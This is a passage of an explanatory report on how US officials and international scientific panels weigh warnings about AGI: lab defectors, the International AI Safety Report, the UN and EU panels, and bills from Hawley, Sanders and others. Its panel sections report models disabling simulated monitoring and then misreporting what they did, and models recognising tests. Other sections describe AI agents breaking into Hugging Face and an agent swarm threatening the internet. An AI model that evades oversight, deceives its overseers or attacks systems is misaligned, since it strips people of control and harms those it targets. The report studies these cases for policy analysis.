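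Alexander and Bak-Coleman draw different conclusions from Page Hedley's career. Alexander cites Hedley's work at OpenAI in 2017, when Hedley proposed a coalition of labs to prevent an arms race, as a sign that Amodei's group was sincere. Bak-Coleman cites the same job, followed by posts at a Georgetown think tank and an effective altruist funder, as an example of the revolving door. A long career in AI safety can support either reading. Alexander has a connection of his own, since he and Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about AI escaping human control.

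### What a sacrifice proves

Psychologists have found that people trust speakers more when they argue against their own interests. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave students an article in which either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor discussed the power of the courts. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he wanted weaker courts, but was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he wanted stronger ones.

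Adam Berinsky found a similar effect in politics in *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (2017). Americans were more willing to reject a false rumour that President Obama's health law would create "death panels" when a Republican politician corrected it. This finding supports calling former lab employees as witnesses, and suggests that a Republican who had opposed AI regulation might persuade other Republicans better than any researcher.

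Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken (1978) distinguished two reasons for doubting a speaker. The speaker may know the truth but hide it to please an audience or employer, or may have learned a one-sided version of it. By quitting Anthropic, Coxon left the employer he might have wanted to please, but he had still worked with the same people and learned from them. His sacrifice is therefore a better defense against a charge of industry capture than against one of philanthropic capture.

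Large companies will also produce some alarmed former employees by chance. Suppose 5,000 people work at frontier labs, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of resigning in alarm even if there is no danger. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

Under these assumptions, an official could almost always find a sincere defector to call. The assumptions predict only about five defectors, so a larger number would be stronger evidence. Alexander says that dozens have left to warn about AI, but friends and colleagues may influence one another, so their departures are weaker evidence than the same number of independent decisions. What a defector saw is usually better evidence than the fact that he left. For example, an inspector could investigate Coxon's statement in New York that people at the labs do not check AI-written code very carefully.

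### The incident or the witnesses

The order of events suggests that the July incident mattered more to Congress than any witness. Before Coxon spoke, Representative Ted Lieu had cited the incident to argue for a compulsory "kill switch" in AI systems, according to his office. Sanders's invitation mentioned both Coxon's post and the incident. Hawley announced his liability bill the day before the September hearing, so the testimony cannot have given him the idea.

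Coxon clearly affected the timing. Seven weeks passed between OpenAI's admission and his resignation without a comparable burst of statements from members of Congress. But Congress is usually away in August, and it was just returning when he posted. He gave members a simple story when they could act on it, shortly before an election.

Earlier defectors provide a rough comparison. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, and in September of that year Saunders told the Senate that AGI might be only a few years away. They had similar credentials and a similar message, but their warnings caused no rush of this kind. No AI agents had recently broken into another company at that time. AI was also much less capable and the public less worried, so the break-in may not explain the whole difference.

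Neither the witnesses nor the incident visibly changed the minds of the senators who were most concerned about China. Rick Scott of Florida kept raising the Chinese threat at the hearing, and Ernst still opposed a pause. Ashley Moody, another Florida Republican, did ask about incident reporting and transparency. In the House, Republican leaders gave no sign in September that they planned broad AI legislation, and members had only four working days left before the election.

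## Scientific panels nominated by governments

A standing scientific panel gets its authority from its members' expertise and the number of governments behind it. Governments or an international body choose the members, who summarise published research, send drafts to outside reviewers and record where experts disagree. An official who cites the panel's findings is relying on people whom many governments, including rivals, helped to choose, so a single lab or foundation would struggle to steer them all.

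### The International AI Safety Report

Governments asked for the International AI Safety Report at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, and Yoshua Bengio has chaired it from the start. Twenty-nine countries, including China and Ukraine, each nominated an adviser for the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), as did the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries). The United States had an adviser for the first edition, in January 2025, but not for the second.

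The advisers comment on drafts but do not approve the wording. A separate team of more than 30 people, most of them from universities and research groups, wrote the text, and Bengio has final responsibility for it. Governments therefore cannot veto any of the text, but they have not endorsed it either, so a minister who cites the report cannot claim that 29 countries agree with it.

Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and AISI houses its secretariat, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, by the report's Office of the Chair. Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, provides other staff.

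Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Hugging Face and about 30 civil society groups reviewed a draft. The writers decided which comments to accept. Publishing the companies' comments with the writers' replies, as the UN's climate panel does, would let outsiders see how those comments changed the draft.

The list of contributors gives each person's employer but no grants, shares or consulting work. This leaves room for critics to allege philanthropic capture, because Open Philanthropy has funded several of the employers, including Apollo Research, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI. It also helped to fund LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio runs to develop AI that makes predictions without pursuing goals. Bengio and colleagues list that approach among potentially promising research directions. They may well be right, but readers can notice the connection only if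 they know what LawZero does.

The report's contributors included sceptics. Sayash Kapoor was a writer and Arvind Narayanan a senior adviser, and together they wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book about exaggerated claims for AI. Their involvement counts against the criticism that the report is the work of one movement.

### How the writers describe the danger

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. They report that some experts consider human extinction a plausible result. Others think AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues don't choose between these views, and call loss of control a risk with "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity".

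The chapter is firmer about what researchers have observed. In laboratory tests, models had switched off simulated monitoring and then given false accounts of what they had done. Models also regularly recognised that they were being tested, which makes a good test result less reassuring. But the chapter also concluded that current systems could not yet cause a loss of control, so both opponents of regulation and officials who want to give a warning can quote it.

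The report presents four OECD scenarios for AI progress by 2030. They range from progress stalling to AI matching or surpassing people at cognitive work, which would amount to AGI. The report calls all four plausible but doesn't assign them probabilities. American intelligence analysts have to attach a probability range to "likely", but "plausible" has no set meaning here. An official can cite the report to show that AGI by 2030 is a serious possibility, but not that it is likely.

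The paper does include one relevant forecast. Researchers asked forecasters how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among AI forecasting specialists and 8% among people with a good general forecasting record.

*Acknowledging Uncertainty Impacts Public Acceptance of Climate Scientists' Predictions* (Lauren Howe and colleagues, 2019) tested how Americans respond to this kind of candour in forecasts of sea-level rise. People trusted the scientists more when the forecast included a best and a worst case, but the gain disappeared when the scientists added that unpredictable storm surges made the full effect impossible to quantify. Four scenarios without probabilities are closer to that last message, so an honest account of the dispute over AGI may not win much trust.

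The writers also put an asterisk beside references from AI companies so that readers can spot evidence that comes from labs. They cite five sources for their statement that leading models can recognise tests, and two have an asterisk. A third has none, although it is a study that Apollo Research carried out jointly with OpenAI, using reasoning records from an OpenAI model. The asterisks therefore understate how much of the evidence depended on a lab's cooperation.

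### Who has used the report

The British and Indian technology ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 edition. Australian officials summarised it and named their country's adviser on a government page, *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), last updated in June 2026. These are signs of official acceptance, but governments that nominated advisers had good reason to welcome the report.

California offers a better example of the International AI Safety Report's influence. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts for advice on frontier AI. In their June 2025 report, the experts borrowed the first edition's division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society, and legislators then drew on the group's work when they wrote SB 53. The International AI Safety Report was one source among many, so it probably contributed little to the law.

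An American official who cites the 2026 edition cannot tell colleagues that their own government nominated an adviser. The choice of subjects could also draw criticism. The writers dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage from that edition to concentrate on risks from the most capable models, and explained that other bodies cover the omitted subjects. But someone who believes, as the AI Now Institute does, that talk of AGI distracts from present harm could call the selection biased even if every finding were accurate.

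### The UN panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and covers those wider subjects. Three UN bodies reviewed applications from more than 2,600 candidates before Secretary-General António Guterres recommended the 40, according to his *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. On February 12, 2026, the General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

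That objection concerned the UN's powers and could not have been answered by disclosing members' interests. Ukraine's delegate raised a more specific objection, saying that the expert nominated by Russia had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a state-owned bank, and might have a conflict of interest. Involving many governments makes capture by a company less likely, but it also invites suspicion that members serve the states that nominated them.

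The panel's members have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source, but most accusations of industry capture concern jobs and investments, not instructions. The panel includes Joëlle Barral, who has directed research at Google DeepMind, and Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba's cloud business. Their knowledge is useful, but their presence makes it harder to describe the panel as independent of the industry. The panel's donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and a private foundation, the Omidyar Network Fund. Britain's delegate urged members to publish their procedures for using evidence and handling disagreement.

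The members published their first findings in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on July 1, after about three months of work. They wrote that there were "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions" and warned that the gap between AI's abilities and methods for managing its risks might lead to catastrophe. Their summary does not mention the experts who think a loss of control is implausible. The panel is drawn from every region and co-chaired by Bengio, yet it was blunter than his smaller team had been in February. Members could accept strong wording more easily because a disclaimer says that none of them has to endorse every point. The disclaimer also makes their names on the report weaker evidence of agreement than the ten signatures on the 9/11 Commission's report.

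In a United Nations press release, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, called the findings "independently verified". That overstates what the panel did. Its job is to assess existing research, and it repeated Anthropic's own figures for Mythos Preview, including a score of 83.1% on a test of reproducing known software flaws. It also cited the Anthropic cyberattack report that alarmed Chris Murphy. Its members warned that government experts "primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share". A UN panel can judge whether a lab's claim is consistent with other research, but its endorsement is not a substitute for testing the claim.

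### The EU's rules on independence

The European Union's scientific panel, which advises on enforcing the AI Act, has much stricter rules. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members from working for an AI provider during their two-year term, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. Members must declare any interest, their own or a close relative's, that people might reasonably think compromises them. The European Commission publishes the declarations and can dismiss a member who breaks the rules.

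These rules would have addressed several complaints about American advisers. Eric Schmidt would have broken them by keeping undisclosed AI investments while he chaired the NSCAI. The duty to declare is broad enough to cover a foundation grant, though a grant does not disqualify anyone. The ban applies to a member's own contracts but does not mention those of the member's employer, which leaves a gap. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research has worked with OpenAI, sits on the panel.

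The panel can also seek evidence that labs have not volunteered. If a third of its members agree, it can ask the AI Office, the EU body that enforces the act, to have the Commission demand information from a company, though the office can refuse. A simple majority can issue a formal alert about a dangerous model, so a few dissenters cannot block a warning.

The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June 2026, after an open call for applications rather than nominations by governments. The panel held a special meeting on October 9 about incidents in which developers had lost control of models and AI that improves itself. The Commission's page on the panel, updated in early November, listed the meeting but no resulting alert.

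The three panels overlap too much for an official to cite them as separate confirmation of the same danger. Bengio sits on all three, and at least ten of the EU panel's 60 members, including its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, wrote, advised on or reviewed the 2026 International AI Safety Report. The panels also read much of the same research.

### The climate precedent

Governments already had long experience of this kind of panel through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN's environment and weather agencies set up in 1988. Volunteer scientists write its reports, and both experts and governments review the drafts. Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, with the scientists present to reject changes the evidence does not support. Oil-exporting countries take part, so they can't easily dismiss the summary as someone else's opinion.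 Bengio's report has no comparable step, so its writers have more freedom, but governments commit to less.

Governments drew on the IPCC's first report, published in 1990, when they negotiated the UN climate treaty of 1992. Still, in 1996 the physicist Frederick Seitz accused IPCC scientists of corrupting the review process by changing a chapter after governments had accepted it. The chapter's lead author, Benjamin Santer, replied that he had made the changes in response to reviewers, as the rules required. The IPCC adopted a policy on conflicts of interest only in 2011, after an error about Himalayan glaciers had led to an outside review. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the panel.

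In *Rational Irrationality* (2016), John Cook and Stephan Lewandowsky tested whether scientific agreement persuades doubters. They told Australians and Americans that 97% of climate scientists agreed that humans were causing global warming. Strong supporters of free markets tend to doubt this more than other people do. In Australia, they moved further towards accepting it than others did, but in the United States they became less accepting of it.

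The American result makes sense if some listeners think scientists would be more likely to announce agreement if the claim were false. Those listeners would take more signatures as evidence of a larger conspiracy. Cook and Lewandowsky attributed the reaction to a small number of conservatives, so a panel may still persuade many ordinary doubters. They tested a statement of consensus rather than the IPCC's procedures. AI scientists also do not have 97% agreement on loss of control.

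### The price of agreement

Broad agreement can also make a panel too cautious. In 2007 the IPCC projected 18 to 59 centimetres of sea-level rise by the end of the century, but left out rapid changes in the flow of ice sheets because scientists could not yet estimate them well. Keynyn Brysse and colleagues (2013) argued in *Climate Change Prediction* that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama", partly because they fear accusations of alarmism. AI scientists who expect to be called tools of the labs have a similar reason to be cautious.

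This caution makes the absence of a warning less informative. Suppose a panel warns only 40% of the time when the danger is real, and 5% of the time when it is not. A warning from it would raise the invented senator's belief in danger from 20% to 67%, almost as much as one from the government laboratory in the earlier example. If the panel gave no warning, her belief would fall only to 14%, whereas a clean result from the laboratory would lower it to 3%. An official can therefore make good use of a cautious panel's warning, but opponents should not treat its silence as evidence of safety.

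Delay is harder to excuse in AI than in climate science. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, wrote that AI agents could not yet work alone for long periods. They estimated that agents might complete software projects lasting several hours by 2027 or 2028. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was finishing cybersecurity tasks that would take an expert at least eight hours. These are different kinds of task, but their account of what agents could do was clearly out of date within months. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its findings about two weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents. According to the panel's *Preliminary Report*, its next annual report is due in time for a meeting in May 2027.

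Short updates can fill some of the gap. Bengio's team issued two in late 2025, and the UN panel plans briefs on fast-moving subjects. Panel members can also speak as individuals. On September 23, 2026, Bengio told the UN Security Council that AI agents had done things that "would be crimes if committed by a human", and that the Council faced "an unprecedented threat" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*).

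Bengio's speech was the kind of AGI warning officials often want, but he was speaking for himself, and a sceptic could point out that he had been worried for years. The speech was much stronger than the report he had led in February. The July attack accounts for some of the difference. The rest may be because his co-writers and reviewers had restrained him in the report, which would give a sceptic more reason to believe it than the speech.

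## Backing measures the companies oppose

A scientific panel can tell legislators how serious a danger is, but an official who warns about AGI usually has to propose a response too, and critics check the proposal for signs of whom she serves. They will struggle to accuse her of serving the labs if she supports a rule the labs are fighting, but the accusation is easy to make if a lab has requested the rule, even if she thought of it first.

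However, it isn't always clear what the labs want. They disagree with one another, change their minds, and may complain about rules they could live with. Who would gain if a rule became law is a better guide than whether the labs say they oppose it.

### Who gains from each kind of rule

Under a licensing system, a company needs the government's permission to develop or release a powerful model. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed one in 2023. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, objected in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that only some companies could cope with such a system, and that it "concentrates existing monopolies". If a licence cost $20 million in tests, lawyers and paperwork, it would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but triple the cost of a $10 million one.

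Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy replied that rules for frontier models would burden only companies with vast resources, and so would help start-ups that build less dangerous systems. That is true if the law exempts small training runs and the exemption lasts. But if the law sets a fixed threshold for computing power, more firms will cross it as computing gets cheaper. The labs disagreed about licensing in 2023. Sam Altman of OpenAI urged Congress to adopt it, while Jack Clark of Anthropic opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

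Supporters of licensing also point out that governments license other dangerous products, such as medicines and aircraft. Dario Amodei made the comparison with aircraft in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), which proposed compulsory testing of frontier models and a power to block unsafe releases.

Opponents also cite aviation. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column, says the US Civil Aeronautics Board approved no new major airline in 40 years. But the board controlled routes and fares. When Congress began removing those controls in 1978, new airlines entered the market, although every aircraft still needed a safety certificate. The example therefore counts more against licences that limit competition than against licences that test for safety. Safety regulators can also become too close to companies, as they did when they let Boeing's own employees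 do much of the certification work on 737 MAX aircraft, two of which crashed, killing 346 people.

Other measures distribute gains and losses differently.

| Measure | Who would probably gain | Who would probably lose | What companies have said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for powerful models | Large labs, unless the law exempts small developers | Start-ups and makers of open models | In 2023, Altman was for them and Clark against |
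| Liability for damage | Victims | Developers whose systems cause damage | OpenAI offered to work with Hawley on safety laws but did not mention liability |
| Outside audits | Evaluators and auditing firms | Labs that want to keep outsiders away | Anthropic is in favour |
| A ban or pause | Foreign developers, and perhaps labs that are already ahead | Labs that have spent most on their next models | Some in the industry oppose a pause without an international deal |
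| A federal law that overrides state laws | Companies that operate nationally | States that want stricter rules | Most of the industry is in favour, according to Scott Wiener |

Many bills combine several measures. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that Senate negotiators were working on in September 2026. The draft would make AI companies owe the public a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws. An official who backed such a bill for its power to block models would also have to defend overriding state laws, which most of the industry wanted.

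### Murphy's attack on the China argument

Technology companies have often told Washington that regulation would let China win the AI race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a newspaper advertisement in which Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

In June 2025 Senator Chris Murphy published an essay calling this argument a fraud on the public and on "pliant, gullible political leaders", according to his office. He pointed out that China had regulated AI since 2021 and had still produced DeepSeek's models. He named Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Apple as companies racing to release "job-killing AGI", and dismissed their talk of ethics as "whitewash". Axios reported that he had watched AI leaders support regulation when they visited his office, then back away from it after Trump returned to power.

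The labs do not appear to have answered the essay publicly. When Murphy repeated Anthropic's cyberattack report five months later, Yann LeCun accused him only of being fooled. Murphy's record of attacking the companies probably made it harder to call him their ally, but an official who opposes an industry can still believe its claims too readily.

Even Murphy's June essay relied partly on what lab executives had told him. He wrote that every executive he had met admitted to building a machine that they could not understand or control. The admission helps his case because it seems to go against the executives' own interests, but readers have only his account of these private meetings.

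Murphy's essay called for strong government intervention but did not endorse a particular bill, so it is hard to say what resulted from it. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws, as critics of the industry had wanted. Many state officials from both parties had also opposed the ban, and nothing links the vote to the essay.

### Hawley's two bills

In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal replaced licensing with mandatory testing. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would have the Energy Department test the most advanced AI systems. MeriTalk reported that developers would have to take part and give the department information before deploying a system. Legisletter's *S. 2938* adds that the programme would start within 90 days of enactment and that companies that did not comply would be fined at least $1 million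 a day.

The bill covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times another draft's threshold, which David Sacks later criticised. It would also make the department study options for managing superintelligence, including nationalisation, which a lab would be unlikely to ask for.

*Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, presented the bill as a check on "Big Tech companies". The bill does not seem to have attracted the accusations of capture that the two senators' licensing plan did in 2023, when Blumenthal had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI. The new framing may have helped, but critics also had less reason to attack a bill that was not advancing. No lab seems to have campaigned publicly for or against it.

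The senators tried again after the Hugging Face break-in. They asked congressional leaders for a vote and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before the election. Legisletter lists no action on the bill since the day Hawley introduced it, when the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee.

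On September 29, 2026, Hawley announced a second bill. Roll Call reported that it would make companies liable for recklessly designing an AI system and users liable for recklessly deploying one. It would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies and users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. OpenAI said it looked forward to working with Hawley on legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", but this statement did not commit it to any position on liability.

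Sacks could hardly call this plan capture, because he had recommended product liability himself two weeks earlier. The plan may even have been too lenient on the labs, since recklessness is usually harder to prove than carelessness. By contrast, Constantin pointed out that the European Union's new rules would apply strict liability to standalone software from December 9. How lenient the plan was would depend largely on whether Hawley's bill left victims free to sue under existing law. Congress had not passed the bill by early December.

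Hawley took a greater political risk than Murphy because he disagreed with his own president and most of his party. A Republican who doubts AGI warnings therefore has more reason to take Hawley's seriously than Murphy's.

### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas went much further. Their bill, unveiled on September 23, 2026, would ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would then have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people or modify their own functions.

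Casar said some people, including some in the technology industry, had objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. He answered that no other industry sets safety limits based on its own tolerance for risk. The bill would have the new department work with the State Department towards such an agreement.

It is hard to argue that the labs wanted a ban on the product they are racing to build. But approval before release is a form of licensing, so Raji's objection could still apply once the pause ended. A pause might also protect the companies already selling the best models. Nobody prominent seems to have accused Sanders of serving the labs, though he used their warnings. He told reporters that it would be irresponsible to let companies continue if their leaders admitted they were losing control.

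The bill had not become law by early December. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants stronger safeguards, praised its sponsors but preferred "a more measured approach". According to Reason magazine, Casar said in November that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, would be a priority in the next Congress.

### Sanders and Bannon

A week before the bill appeared, Sanders spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, a Washington conference on AI legislation. CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk* puts Bannon, one of Trump's earliest advisers, on the same programme. The article came out before they spoke and does not say that they would share a stage.

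Sanders and Bannon disagree about so much that their shared position is hard to dismiss as a party line. A Trump supporter who distrusts Sanders may still listen to Bannon. But both men are populists who distrust large technology companies, which is the bias most likely to affect their views on AI. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between either of them and a senator who normally defends those companies.

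The labs do not seem to have responded to the event, but the Washington Examiner's suspicions about Amy Kremer suggest that Trump supporters can also be accused of capture by philanthropies. The conference did not put forward a joint bill from Sanders and Bannon, so there is no vote to judge it by. Sanders's own bill had no Republican partner when it appeared.

### The labs ask for limits

Opposing the labs became a less reliable sign of independence on September 12, 2026, when Amodei (2026) asked for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI was increasingly building its own successors, and that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the internet.

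Amodei proposed that labs admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators. Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination between companies would need government support because of legal obstacles. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation.

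Supporters argue that these warnings should count for more than ordinary lobbying because companies do not normally ask the government to restrain them. Delay can be expensive. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in Trump's White House, says labs recover much of a model's cost in its first few months on sale, before competitors catch up (quoted in Willison, 2026).

A lab would lose less from a delay if its rivals had to wait too. Suppose a model earns $500 million a week for its first 20 weeks and very little afterwards. If one lab waits 13 weeks while its rivals carry on, it could lose up to $6.5 billion. If every lab waits 13 weeks, their models stay competitive for longer and most of that loss disappears. A request for limits on everyone is therefore a much weaker statement against interest than an offer to slow down alone. Amodei wrote that coordination would give labs time for safety work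 "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

Anthropic's market position is another reason for caution. Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. Karpf (2026) added in a shorter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale of shares. That doesn't make the worry insincere, but a slower race might suit Anthropic.

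Solender's article links to a post in which President Trump asked when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and dismissed an AI takeover as a hoax. Both he and the labs' defenders found the request strange, but he treated its strangeness as a reason for suspicion. His description of the regulation also conflicts with the charge of capture, since rules that bankrupted the labs would not benefit them.

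### Sacks's answer

Constantin reported that Sacks told the labs the easiest way to avoid superintelligence "is for you to agree not to build it". Sacks thought they should stop asking for two things in return: relief from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and an approval process that would replace product liability.

This is a reasonable test of sincerity. Anthropic could have delayed its next model without anyone's permission, and that would have been a much greater sacrifice than inviting evaluators into its offices. But a lab can believe its own warning and want every lab to slow down, yet refuse to stop alone because it cannot trust its rivals to do the same. If they continue, it loses money and influence while the danger remains almost as great.

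Sacks's advice also raises a problem under American antitrust law, which he wanted to leave alone. The law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. A lab may stop on its own, but labs that "agree" to stop, as he suggested, could be sued. A narrow safety agreement might survive in court, but a cautious company would want to know that before joining one.

Officials can respond to accusations of capture without giving the labs everything they want. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse", but still proposed a structure for safety talks between the companies. Karpf thought Amodei's comparison of outside evaluators to bank supervisors left out the government penalties that make bank supervision work. Both criticisms are arguments for more public control, whereas Sacks told CBS News that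 it was up to developers to make their technology safe.

He also aimed his reply at the companies, and it gives legislators little reason not to act. If the danger is real and the labs cannot trust one another to slow down, a law may be the only way to make them all do so.

### When an official agrees with the labs

When Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their testing bill in 2025, they could present compulsory testing as something to impose on the industry. A year later, Amodei was asking for compulsory tests and a government power to block releases. The bill's text had not changed, but an opponent could now say that it resembled Anthropic's plan.

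They can reply that they proposed it first, and that their fines and the possibility of nationalisation go beyond what Anthropic requested. An official without such a record has to rely on the details of her proposal. She could accept a lab's warning but reject an antitrust exemption, keep state laws in force, or add penalties that the lab left out. She could also treat the warning, as Sanders did, as the companies' admission that they need outside control, without taking their advice on what that control should be.

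The companies' disagreements make this defense a little easier. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself. Any position on those talks put a senator on the same side as at least one leading lab, so agreeing with a lab would prove very little about capture.

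The labs' support did not produce a law either. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of September, and the White House settled for voluntary commitments under which the companies hire their own auditors. Amodei's November proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thought the prospects might change when Democrats took control of Congress in January, though the White House could still resist.

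### The costs of looking independent

A rule that a lab opposes probably goes against the lab's interests, but it may not make anyone safer. The Sanders and Casar bill illustrates this risk. Its list of forbidden traits, if read broadly, could cover products that people use every day, because existing models have already deceived people in tests. Reason similarly argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. A narrower rule might do more good but look more like something a lab would accept.

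Liability is hard to portray as a favor to large labs, and it suits the damage Hawley described, such as an AI agent shutting down a hospital's emergency room or a bank. But AGI warnings are often about losses that no company could pay for, and if AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. Liability for small accidents may still help prevent large ones by making companies more careful, because both can have the same causes. But an official who chose liability only to avoid the charge of capture would leave much of her own warning unaddressed.

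Attacking the companies can also give listeners a new reason to doubt the speaker. Murphy told Perrigo (2025), in *TIME100 AI 2025*, that it would be "good politics" for whichever party took the threat to jobs seriously, and Axios mentioned that he might run for president in 2028. He may be sincere, but a warning that helps his career doesn't go against his own interest.

The hypothetical senator would have to discount a warning from a politician who dislikes technology companies, as she would one from a lab that profits from alarm. If he gives false warnings as often as the lab does, his warning alone would also put her estimate of the probability of danger at 27%. If he and the lab reached their conclusions independently, both warnings together would raise it to 36%. She would learn more from a legislator who usually sides with the technology industry but opposes it on AGI.
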